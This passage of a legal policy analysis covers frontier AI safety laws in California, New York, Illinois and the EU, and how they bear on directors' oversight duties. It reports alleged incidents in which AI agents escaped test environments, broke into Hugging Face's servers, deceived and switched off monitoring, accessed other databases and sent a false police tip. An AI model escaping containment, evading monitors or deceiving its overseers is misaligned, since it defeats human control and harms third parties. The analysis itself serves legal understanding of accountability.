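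A developer has less room to argue that it complied when its framework sets a numerical limit. In August 2025 xAI adopted a rule against deploying a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK test. A week later, Gallagher reports, it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent. xAI said the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, but if a developer did the same under a binding framework today, the attorney general would only have to show that the rule covered the model and that the model's score exceeded the limit.

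A developer can also change its framework. If the change is material, the developer must publish it with a justification within 30 days, but the Act sets no standard for the justification. Saying that competitors have released similar models would seem to be enough, if true. The developer needs no one's permission and can act on the change immediately. It might release a model under new rules and publish them a few weeks later, though the attorney general could argue that the published version remains binding until the developer replaces it.

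Suppose a board learns that a model has failed a test its framework requires, deletes the requirement and approves the release the next day. It has probably avoided a breach of SB 53, much as Massey's directors could have lobbied to change a mining law they disliked. But the minutes would still be evidence that the directors understood the danger, and the published justification for the change would have to be truthful. A developer that released the model first and changed its framework afterwards would have a much weaker defense, because the Act doesn't make amendments retroactive.

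Some people think this flexibility is a strength. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined OpenAI, has argued that AI is changing too quickly for lawmakers to write the best standards, according to Gallagher. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Gallagher responds that somebody other than the companies could write the standards. In the United States, an independent board writes the accounting rules that public companies follow, and a federal regulator oversees the board.

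### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a developer had violated SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, meaning it might be able to automate serious hacking. The Midas Project said this classification required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for example by deceiving people or sabotaging research. It accused OpenAI of releasing the model without those safeguards.

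OpenAI had anticipated the argument in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It wrote that it had "recently realized" that its framework was ambiguous and could suggest that High cybersecurity capability alone required the safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only when that capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability, but it admitted that it had no robust way to test for it and was relying on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks.

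The same document shows that OpenAI could not easily have claimed to have the safeguards in place. It monitored its employees' use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this did not prevent harm in the way an adequate report on safeguards for internal use would require. The dispute was therefore mostly about whether the framework required those safeguards for this model.

OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It also said that the model had gone through its full testing and governance process, and that its internal Safety Advisory Group had helped confirm that the model lacked long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified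 any unclear wording before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of developers. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an ambiguous framework. In contract disputes, courts often interpret unclear wording against the party that wrote it, which would hurt OpenAI. But when a law imposes penalties, judges may interpret the ambiguity in the defendant's favor. OpenAI's explanation would also be more convincing if it had published the clarification before it had a model whose compliance depended on it. The system card came out on the day of the release, and in it OpenAI promised clearer wording only in future versions of the framework.

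Even if OpenAI was wrong, the complaint would not be enough for an oversight claim. Directors who reasonably relied on advice that the framework did not require the safeguards could defend themselves as TransUnion's directors did. Stockholders would need evidence that the directors understood the framework as the Midas Project did and allowed the release anyway, or adopted the narrower reading only as an excuse.

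A board would find it harder to rely on the same ambiguity twice. Once a watchdog has publicly accused a developer of violating its framework, the directors can ask for a legal opinion and have management rewrite the ambiguous passage. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether the company had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards.

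### The Act's first year

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the Act as a way to produce evidence for later laws. The state trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public agencies can then check what the developers say. The report is mainly a guide to implementing the Act, and it treats some basic choices as still open, including how detailed frameworks should be and how the state should sort incident information. For now, directors of a developer with a thin framework can say in good faith that nobody has told them how detailed it must be.

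The report calls the Act a critical first step, but says that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The lack of information is partly due to the Act's narrow list of critical safety incidents. The weakness in evaluation was apparent before the Act took effect, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned that the law had no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

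The public still has little official information about how often developers report problems. Starting January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized summaries of incident reports, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions of frontier models and their developers by that date.

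In August 2026, after the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The legislature appears to have ended its session on August 31 without amending the Act. It did pass two laws about AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, which WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) lists among the session's most discussed bills. SB 813 sets criteria for independent organizations that verify AI systems. AB 1405 requires the state to create a register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and bars anyone not on it from carrying out covered audits after that date.

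A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so it would seem to include checking whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework. SB 53 does not require an audit, but a developer that promises one in its framework has to obtain it. An auditor's finding that the company had departed from the framework would give the directors written notice of a possible violation.

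SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. According to Gallagher, the White House recommended in March 2026 that Congress preempt state AI laws, but proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks. If Congress followed that recommendation, a developer's framework could become a voluntary promise again, and stockholders could no longer cite SB 53 when directors decided to ignore the framework.

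## Frontier AI laws in New York, Illinois and the European Union

Under California's SB 53, a company can often release a new model even after its board learns that the model gives expert help with biological weapons. The same release could be illegal in Europe, because the EU AI Act requires developers to reduce the most serious risks from their models as well as disclose them. New York and Illinois have followed California with laws that make a developer keep the safety promises in its framework but let it decide what to promise. New York's legislature passed a ban on unreasonably risky releases in 2025 but later removed it.

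| | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Duties from August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| Must the developer reduce risk? | Only as its framework promises | Only as its framework promises | Yes |
| Independent audit | None | Every year | None in the Act |
| Incident reports | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay" |
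| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### New York's RAISE Act

The final text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), Senate Bill 8828, covers frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York (New York State Senate, 2026). It uses SB 53's thresholds for computing power and revenue, and most of its duties match SB 53's, including the duty to publish a framework and comply with it.

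New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has happened, whereas California allows 15 days from discovery. A developer in New York would have less time to investigate before reporting, but as in the Marriott case, stockholders would still need to show what the directors knew.

A New York framework must also describe "in detail" how the developer handles each required topic. This requirement makes it harder for directors to say in good faith that they thought a page of generalities was enough.

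A large developer must file a statement naming its major owners and contacts, and pay a share of the state's costs, before it can operate a frontier model in New York. This resembles a license, but the developer can file without the state first assessing the model's safety. The fine for a missing statement is $1,000 a day, and a Delaware judge would probably treat a late one as the kind of technical violation that Vice Chancellor Will set aside in *TransUnion*.

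Under the law, a new office in the Department of Financial Services enforces these filing requirements and can also write rules and require more reporting. The office would have trouble using its rulemaking power to forbid dangerous releases, because the legislature has just repealed a provision that forbade them.

### The ban that New York removed

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as passed by the legislature in June 2025, barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also required them to put appropriate safeguards in place before deployment. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by a model acting on its own in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The state could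 seek $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and could ask a court to stop the release.

Deployment included a developer's own use of a model, except use for purposes such as development and testing. So a board could not have avoided the ban just by keeping a dangerous model inside the company.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it. She had objected that the original version imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes the result as a compromise with the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, which borrowed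 most of California's text but kept some New York provisions, though not the ban.

Hochul signed the rewritten law on March 27, 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports. The original was due to take effect on March 19, 90 days after she signed it, so the ban may technically have been in force for about a week.

The ban resembled the one in California's vetoed SB 1047, and directors could have raised the same defense, that experts disagreed about the danger. The ban would have helped stockholders mainly when the company's own safety staff had told the board that the risk was unacceptable and the board had no serious reason to disagree.

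### Illinois and the yearly audit

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on July 6, 2026, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues reported in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also uses California's thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk. Like SB 53 but unlike New York's law, it requires large developers to give safety staff an anonymous reporting channel and to share those reports with directors every quarter.

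From January 1, 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the framework, disclosure and truthfulness rules. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents and must describe any material departures from the rules. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state.

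The law does not require anyone to give the audit report to the board, but directors could hardly claim they had no way of learning about a document on the company's own website. A finding in the report that the company had broken its own framework would be a much clearer red flag than anything SolarWinds' directors received.

A clean audit would help the directors, as KPMG's review helped the directors of AmSouth. It would be weaker evidence of safety, because the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the statute and the developer's own framework, and a developer with a weak framework could pass every year.

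Neither Illinois nor New York gives private parties a right to sue under its frontier AI law. That should not prevent a derivative suit, because the claim in such a suit is that the directors were disloyal to the company. Private parties generally can't sue to enforce federal food and drug law either, but stockholders of Blue Bell and Clovis relied on it in their derivative suits.

### The EU's duty to reduce risk

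The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation, imposes extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk. Systemic risk is the risk that a model's most advanced capabilities will cause large-scale harm in the EU, for example to public health or safety. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act applies to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

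Article 55 of the Act requires these companies to:

- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing,
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, sale or use,
- report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, and
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attackers.

Unlike EU law, the American state laws do not impose a duty to mitigate. California's attorney general can penalize a developer for not applying the safeguards it promised, but not for promising too little. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can decide that the safeguards themselves were inadequate. If directors knew that a model gave expert help with biological weapons and approved its European release without any safeguard against such help, stockholders could argue that the directors had knowingly broken the law,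 even if the company had published every test result.

Most boards would approve some safeguards, so the dispute would be about whether those were enough. Article 55 doesn't set a numerical limit on risk, so directors who relied on competent advice could defend themselves as TransUnion's directors did.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice makes the duty more specific. Independent experts wrote it in a process the Commission organized, and the Commission accepted it in August 2025 as an adequate way for companies to show compliance. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. A company that has not signed must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission how it does so.

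Signers promise to define in advance what level of systemic risk they will accept, and to go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable. They also accept deadlines for first reports of serious incidents, from two days for a severe disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. (Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face intrusion in Europe depends partly on what counts as a serious incident.)

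Because signers set their own limits, the code has some of the weaknesses of an SB 53 framework. It is also not positive law, so a signer that breaks a commitment in it has not necessarily violated the Act. But Article 55 still applies, and a developer that abandoned the code's safeguards would need to show that it had reduced the risk in some other way. Directors who knew the developer had no other safeguards would have a weak defense.

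### European enforcement since August 2026

Companies have owed these duties since August 2, 2025, but have until August 2, 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance. The Commission could not enforce the duties until August 2, 2026, when it gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). A developer with $40 billion in annual revenue could be fined $1.2 billion, enough to justify the cost of a derivative suit, unlike California's $1 million penalty.

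The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On September 11, after a series of incidents involving AI agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that developers should "get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall their models, as Cornelißen reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). By late November the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

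A request for information from the Commission would be a weak red flag on its own, because it is not a finding that the company broke the law. A careful board should still ask what the company told the Commission and whether the answer was complete. An order to add a particular safeguard would be a much stronger red flag. The developer could challenge the order in the EU's courts, but directors who chose to ignore it in the meantime, with no legal basis for doing so, would be in a position much like Blankenship's.

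### Can breaking European law be bad faith in Delaware?

Directors of a Delaware company could probably be held liable for knowingly violating a foreign law, though no Delaware court seems to have done so. The EU AI Act applies to a Delaware company that sells a model in Europe. In *Disney*, the Delaware Supreme Court referred to an intent to violate "applicable positive law" and did not limit the phrase to American law. Strine's reasoning in *Massey* also fits foreign law, because a company that breaks the law of a country where it operates is not conducting lawful business there.

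Three rulings support this reading, although the stockholders lost all three. The claims over Mexican fines in *Corbat* and British fines in the Marriott case failed because of gaps in the complaints, and neither judge objected that the laws were foreign.

The third ruling, *Melbourne Municipal Firefighters' Pension Trust Fund v. Jacobs* (2016), was almost entirely about foreign law. The chip company Qualcomm had paid $975 million for violating China's antitrust law. Stockholders argued that the directors had ignored earlier decisions against the company, including ones in South Korea and Japan. Vice Chancellor Tamika Montgomery-Reeves applied the ordinary test for oversight claims and dismissed the suit because the complaint did not support an inference of bad faith. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed in 2017.

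Directors might invoke the old rule that American courts do not enforce other countries' penal laws. But a derivative suit would seek to recover the company's loss from the directors who knowingly caused it, rather than to collect a fine for the Commission. The directors' duty to the company comes from Delaware law.

Directors would have a better defense if American law forbade something that European law required. If they could not obey both, choosing American law would hardly be disloyal, though they might have to explain why they had not withdrawn the model from Europe. Stricter European law does not create such a conflict by itself, because a developer can add a safeguard that California does not require.

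### Federal preemption

Federal law can preempt, or displace, state law, but as of early December 2026, Congress had not preempted the frontier AI laws of California, New York or Illinois. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order does not itself invalidate any state law, so developers still have to obey these laws.

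The privacy group EPIC, which has contested federal attempts at preemption, argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). EPIC is right that a president acting alone cannot do so. Agencies can sometimes preempt state law through regulation, but only with authority from Congress, and no agency has obvious authority over the safety of frontier models.

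In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also require audits of the leading developers twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

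If a board in March 2027 knowingly approves a release that violates the company's SB 53 framework, and Congress preempts SB 53 a year later, the stockholders' claim should usually survive. The claim depends on what the directors knew and intended when they approved the release, and SB 53 still bound the company then. The duty of loyalty they allegedly breached comes from Delaware corporate law.

Congress could, however, prevent California from collecting a penalty that the company had not yet paid. Federal law has previously ended state cases over conduct that predated it. In *Hamm v. City of Rock Hill* (1964), the US Supreme Court held that the new Civil Rights Act required states to drop trespass cases against people who had held sit-ins at segregated lunch counters before the Act passed. If the cancelled penalty was the company's only loss, stockholders would have nothing to recover. They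 could still sue over other losses that the violation had caused, such as the cost of a disaster that the skipped test would have prevented.

The claim would be harder to sustain if a court ruled that existing federal law had preempted SB 53 all along. The directors could then argue that there had been no valid law to break. Stockholders could answer that the directors believed the law was valid and chose to violate it anyway, and that this showed as much disloyalty as violating a valid law. *Disney* gives that argument some support because it refers to a director's intent, but Delaware courts do not appear to have settled the point.

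Directors who ignore SB 53 because the president has criticized state AI laws, or because a bill is pending in Congress, are violating a law that is still in force. A board that expects preemption should therefore get legal advice before it stops complying, since relying on it in good faith would probably protect the directors.

If Congress replaced the state laws with one that required audits, as the June draft did, stockholders could base claims over later releases on federal law, as they did in *Caremark* and *Stone*. Illinois has prepared for that possibility by letting developers comply with designated federal rules instead of its own if those rules include equivalent audits. Whatever Congress enacts, the EU AI Act would still require a developer that kept selling its models in Europe to reduce their systemic risks.

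## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. California officials said the event fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. But in November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over it under two older laws not written for AI. A developer's board therefore cannot assume that an accident poses only a business risk when no frontier AI statute covers it.

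### Why SB 53 did not require a report

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53 require some harm, and a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Press accounts of the intrusion mention no injuries. The state's view, which Pho (2026) reported in September in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, is therefore easy to defend.

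The remaining category is more open to argument. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models try to deceive the systems that monitor them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A critic could argue that models able to break into one company could also break into a water utility. OpenAI could answer that entering Hugging Face's servers did not bring its models materially closer to causing a catastrophe on the scale SB 53 describes.

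The state's view makes it very hard for stockholders to claim that OpenAI's directors knowingly let the company miss a reporting deadline. Even if a judge later disagreed with the state, the directors could say that California's officials had read the law the same way.

Pho reported that Scott Wiener, the legislator who wrote SB 53, thinks choosing a narrower law was a mistake. Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have given developers 72 hours to report a model that acted without a user's request and demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53.

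### The investigations

OpenAI disclosed the intrusion on July 21. Officials in other states acted before California did. In August, 15 attorneys general from Republican-led states told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to preserve documents and stop certain high-risk cybersecurity tests. They said OpenAI might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws (Fox Business, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). The Alabama Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena on August 24 (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). More than a dozen states then joined Alabama's investigation, according to the newsletter Shopifreaks (2026).

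Bonta announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Baker (2026) reported on November 2, in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, that Delaware's Department of Justice had also served a subpoena. A year earlier, the department had approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company. Delaware's attorney general also supervises charities, including the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI sent notices to about 100 third parties.

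### What California alleges

California Attorney General Bonta filed the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. It names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants, but no director or officer. Its title page cites two statutes. The Unfair Competition Law (UCL) forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public officials act against a public nuisance, which is a condition that harms or endangers a whole community or a large number of people.

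SB 53 is not one of the two, but it could still matter because a business practice is "unlawful" under the UCL if it violates almost any other law. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If those policies include the safety framework that SB 53 makes binding, ignoring them was illegal whether or not OpenAI had to report the intrusion.

Bonta says that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in an environment they could escape, after deliberately removing or leaving out the safeguards it builds into its public models. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it days later. OpenAI had allegedly assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. Bonta says the company has since admitted to his office that it lost control of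 its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The most important allegation for directors is Bonta's claim that, in the weeks before the intrusion, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's resources. The difference between ignoring a sign and missing it can decide an oversight case. The complaint's opening paragraphs describe what "OpenAI" knew, but don't specify which executives saw the signs or whether anyone told the board. They blame an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety. That may be enough against a company, but stockholders suing the directors would need to specify who knew about the signs and when.

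California is seeking civil penalties and a court order changing how OpenAI works. Boone reports that Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he considers dangerous. The UCL allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 lost agents as one violation, the penalty for them would be at most $200,000, but it can also count misleading statements separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh. A judgment of that size would give stockholders a loss large enough to justify a suit, but a penalty under SB 53 might not.

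OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit seems to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said the company takes misalignment seriously and has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions. No court has ruled on Bonta's allegations.

### Breaking the law through a model nobody told to

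KQED reported that OpenAI had told the models to hack as part of a test, but not to leave the test environment or break into another company's servers. That makes a charge under ordinary hacking laws difficult. The main federal statute requires intentional access, and California's computer crime law applies to someone who "knowingly" accesses a computer without permission. If nobody at OpenAI knew what the models were doing, the company probably did not violate either law. That could change if an engineer saw agents using outsiders' computers and let them continue, which is another reason the alleged warning signs matter.

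Under the UCL, by contrast, California can try to show that OpenAI's own practices were unfair or deceptive. People at OpenAI chose those practices when they decided to test the models with fewer safeguards and wrote the statements about oversight. The state does not have to prove that anyone wanted the models to enter Hugging Face, or meant to deceive the public, so long as the statements were likely to mislead people. A company can therefore violate the UCL through a model's unintended act if the way it ran the model was unlawful, unfair or deceptive. But if the state relied on a hacking statute to show that a practice was "unlawful", it would still have to prove the intent or knowledge that statute requires.

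Nuisance liability also depends on what the company did. In a 2017 case over lead paint, a California appeals court held manufacturers liable for promoting a product they knew to be hazardous. Bonta would want to prove something similar about OpenAI's tests. OpenAI could reply that its models' entry into one private company's servers did not endanger a community. The state seems to have anticipated this argument, since it also points to other incidents and to the danger for anyone who relies on the internet.

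Since January 2026, a separate California statute, AB 316, has barred defendants that developed or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Bonta calls the intrusion "entirely foreseeable" (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*) and rejects the idea that "we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). Even with the autonomy defense barred, a claim under a hacking statute still requires proof of intent.

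OpenAI could raise a more serious objection to the UCL claim, that a judge should not use a general consumer statute to impose much the same standard as SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. But the California Supreme Court held in 1999, in a case about cell phone sales, that another law blocks a UCL claim only if it bars the suit or clearly permits the conduct. SB 53 does not clearly permit a developer to let its models attack other companies.

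If the UCL claim succeeds, the intrusion was a compliance failure even though SB 53 did not require a report. The directors would still be in a better position than the company, because stockholders would have to prove bad faith. Directors would have difficulty knowing that a practice is "unfair" before a court has said so, and those who relied on competent legal advice could defend themselves as TransUnion's directors did. The deception claim is more dangerous for them, because they can recognize the problem without legal advice if management tells them that nobody is watching the tests and then tells the public that somebody always is.

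### Suits by advocacy groups

Private groups have made similar claims. On September 29, Lotz (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group, had sued, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". OpenAI called the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

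On November 12 Public Citizen and three other groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI subsidiaries under the UCL. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists several incidents besides the one at Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents allegedly gained access to an Australian government health care database and tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library. An Anthropic model sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police, and another got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. Private plaintiffs can sue under the UCL only if they have lost money or property, so these groups' case may not proceed as far as the attorney general's.

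The list matters to Anthropic's directors even if the suit fails. Under *Corbat*, trouble at OpenAI would not have been a red flag for them, but the false tip came from Anthropic's own model. The groups also quote a November filing in which Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. After that filing, its directors could hardly deny knowing that model safety was critical to the company.

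### Did OpenAI have to report the intrusion in Europe?

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly than SB 53 defines a critical safety incident. Besides death and serious harm to health, the Act's definition includes serious harm to property and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, such as data protection law. The code of practice that OpenAI signed specifically lists serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model as reportable, and it gives the developer five days to send a first report. The Hugging Face intrusion seems to fit the code's description of a reportable breach well.

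OpenAI's best counterargument is that the Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. California describes the models as experimental versions. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI could say it never meant to test anything outside its own systems. The argument would be weaker if the experimental models were versions of a model OpenAI already sold in Europe.

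OpenAI probably should have reported the intrusion under the code, but it is uncertain whether the Act required a report. Because the code is not positive law, stockholders would have trouble basing a claim on a failure to report. The European Commission also could not yet fine developers when the intrusion happened.

### What the directors could have known before July

The public facts do not favor a first-prong claim that OpenAI's board had no reporting system for model safety. When California and Delaware cleared the restructuring in 2025, OpenAI agreed to keep a committee that reviews each model's safety and security, Shopifreaks noted. This Safety and Security Committee can stop a release. It belongs to the Foundation's board, but the Foundation and OpenAI Group had nearly the same directors when the agreement took effect.

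Boeing's directors had a committee, but it did not protect them because it had never looked at airplane safety. A stockholder of OpenAI would want to know whether OpenAI's committee had ever asked how the company confines models during tests. Many safety reviews concentrate on what a model might do after release, but the Hugging Face intrusion happened before release. If the committee reviewed every release but never heard about test environments, the case would be closer than it looks from outside. The directors would still have a good defense in *SolarWinds*, where one briefing in 26 months was enough.

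The agreement with the attorneys general could also hurt the directors. It requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' profits, on safety and security, so they could not easily defend a weak test environment as a reasonable tradeoff for moving faster. It is unclear whether the agreement is positive law. The directors would compare it to the card industry's security standard in the Marriott case, which bound Marriott only by contract. Stockholders would compare it to TransUnion's consent order, since OpenAI made its promises to law enforcement officials to get their approval. The stockholders' comparison seems better, but no Delaware court has considered it.

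The second prong requires a warning that reached the board. OpenAI had written about the danger of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to Bonta, but general warnings did not count in *Citigroup* or *SolarWinds*. The Midas Project's February 2026 complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex was more specific, and the directors probably heard about it. But it concerned a different model. OpenAI also disputed the accusation, according to Fortune, and the directors could have believed its explanation in good faith.

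The warning signs in the weeks before the intrusion would be much stronger evidence if anyone told the board about them. They concerned OpenAI's own agents and, on Bonta's account, showed that these agents had already escaped. If only engineers knew about the signs, they resemble the SolarWinds password, which the directors never heard about. An executive responsible for research security who saw the signs and did not report them upward would be more exposed to liability under *McDonald's*.

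### What they have known since

OpenAI's directors must have known about the intrusion once the company announced it on July 21. Like the first Boeing crash, it was a specific, public warning about the company's own product. An oversight claim about the period after the announcement would therefore depend on how the directors responded.

They seem to have done much more than Boeing's board, which put off any investigation of its own. In August OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems (Insurance Journal, *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). It also promised more isolated test environments, less internet access and more computing power for monitoring (Holtzclaw, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*, 2026). On these facts a judge would probably see an attempt to fix the problem.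 Under *Corbat*, the attempt could be slow and partly unsuccessful without being in bad faith.

In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to Boone. This is a warning about the system the directors would rely on to learn of another escape. If they learned of the problem and let the same work continue with no new checks, stockholders would have a much stronger second-prong claim than they have over the events of July. The directors would probably be safe from such a claim if they asked for repairs and followed the progress.

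The timing of the other incidents also matters. Bonta writes that OpenAI and third parties have "identified" similar attacks since July, but some of those attacks may have happened earlier. An attack in June that OpenAI discovered in September would not show how the board responded to the Hugging Face intrusion. A new attack in October, after months of warnings, would be much stronger evidence about the board's response.

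The timing also limits what stockholders could recover. If the directors first acted in bad faith in the autumn, their bad faith did not cause the July intrusion or its direct costs. Stockholders could recover only losses from later failures, such as penalties for tests the board knowingly allowed to continue.

### No stockholder suit so far

News coverage through early December 2026 does not mention any derivative suit over the intrusion or any stockholder demand for OpenAI's records. The lack of coverage is only weak evidence that no stockholder has demanded records, because a demand starts as a letter to the company and usually becomes public only if the dispute reaches court. Stockholders also have reasons to wait, since investigators are still collecting documents and OpenAI has not yet paid a large fine or settlement.

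OpenAI's ownership also makes an early suit less likely. In August the company was still preparing to sell shares to the public, so its stockholders were mainly the Foundation, Microsoft, other investors and employees, many of whom would rather not disrupt the sale. Delaware generally lets stockholders sue on a company's behalf only over events that happened while they owned shares. Someone who buys OpenAI shares in a public offering could not sue over what the directors did in July 2026, but the rule would not bar a suit over a later failure.

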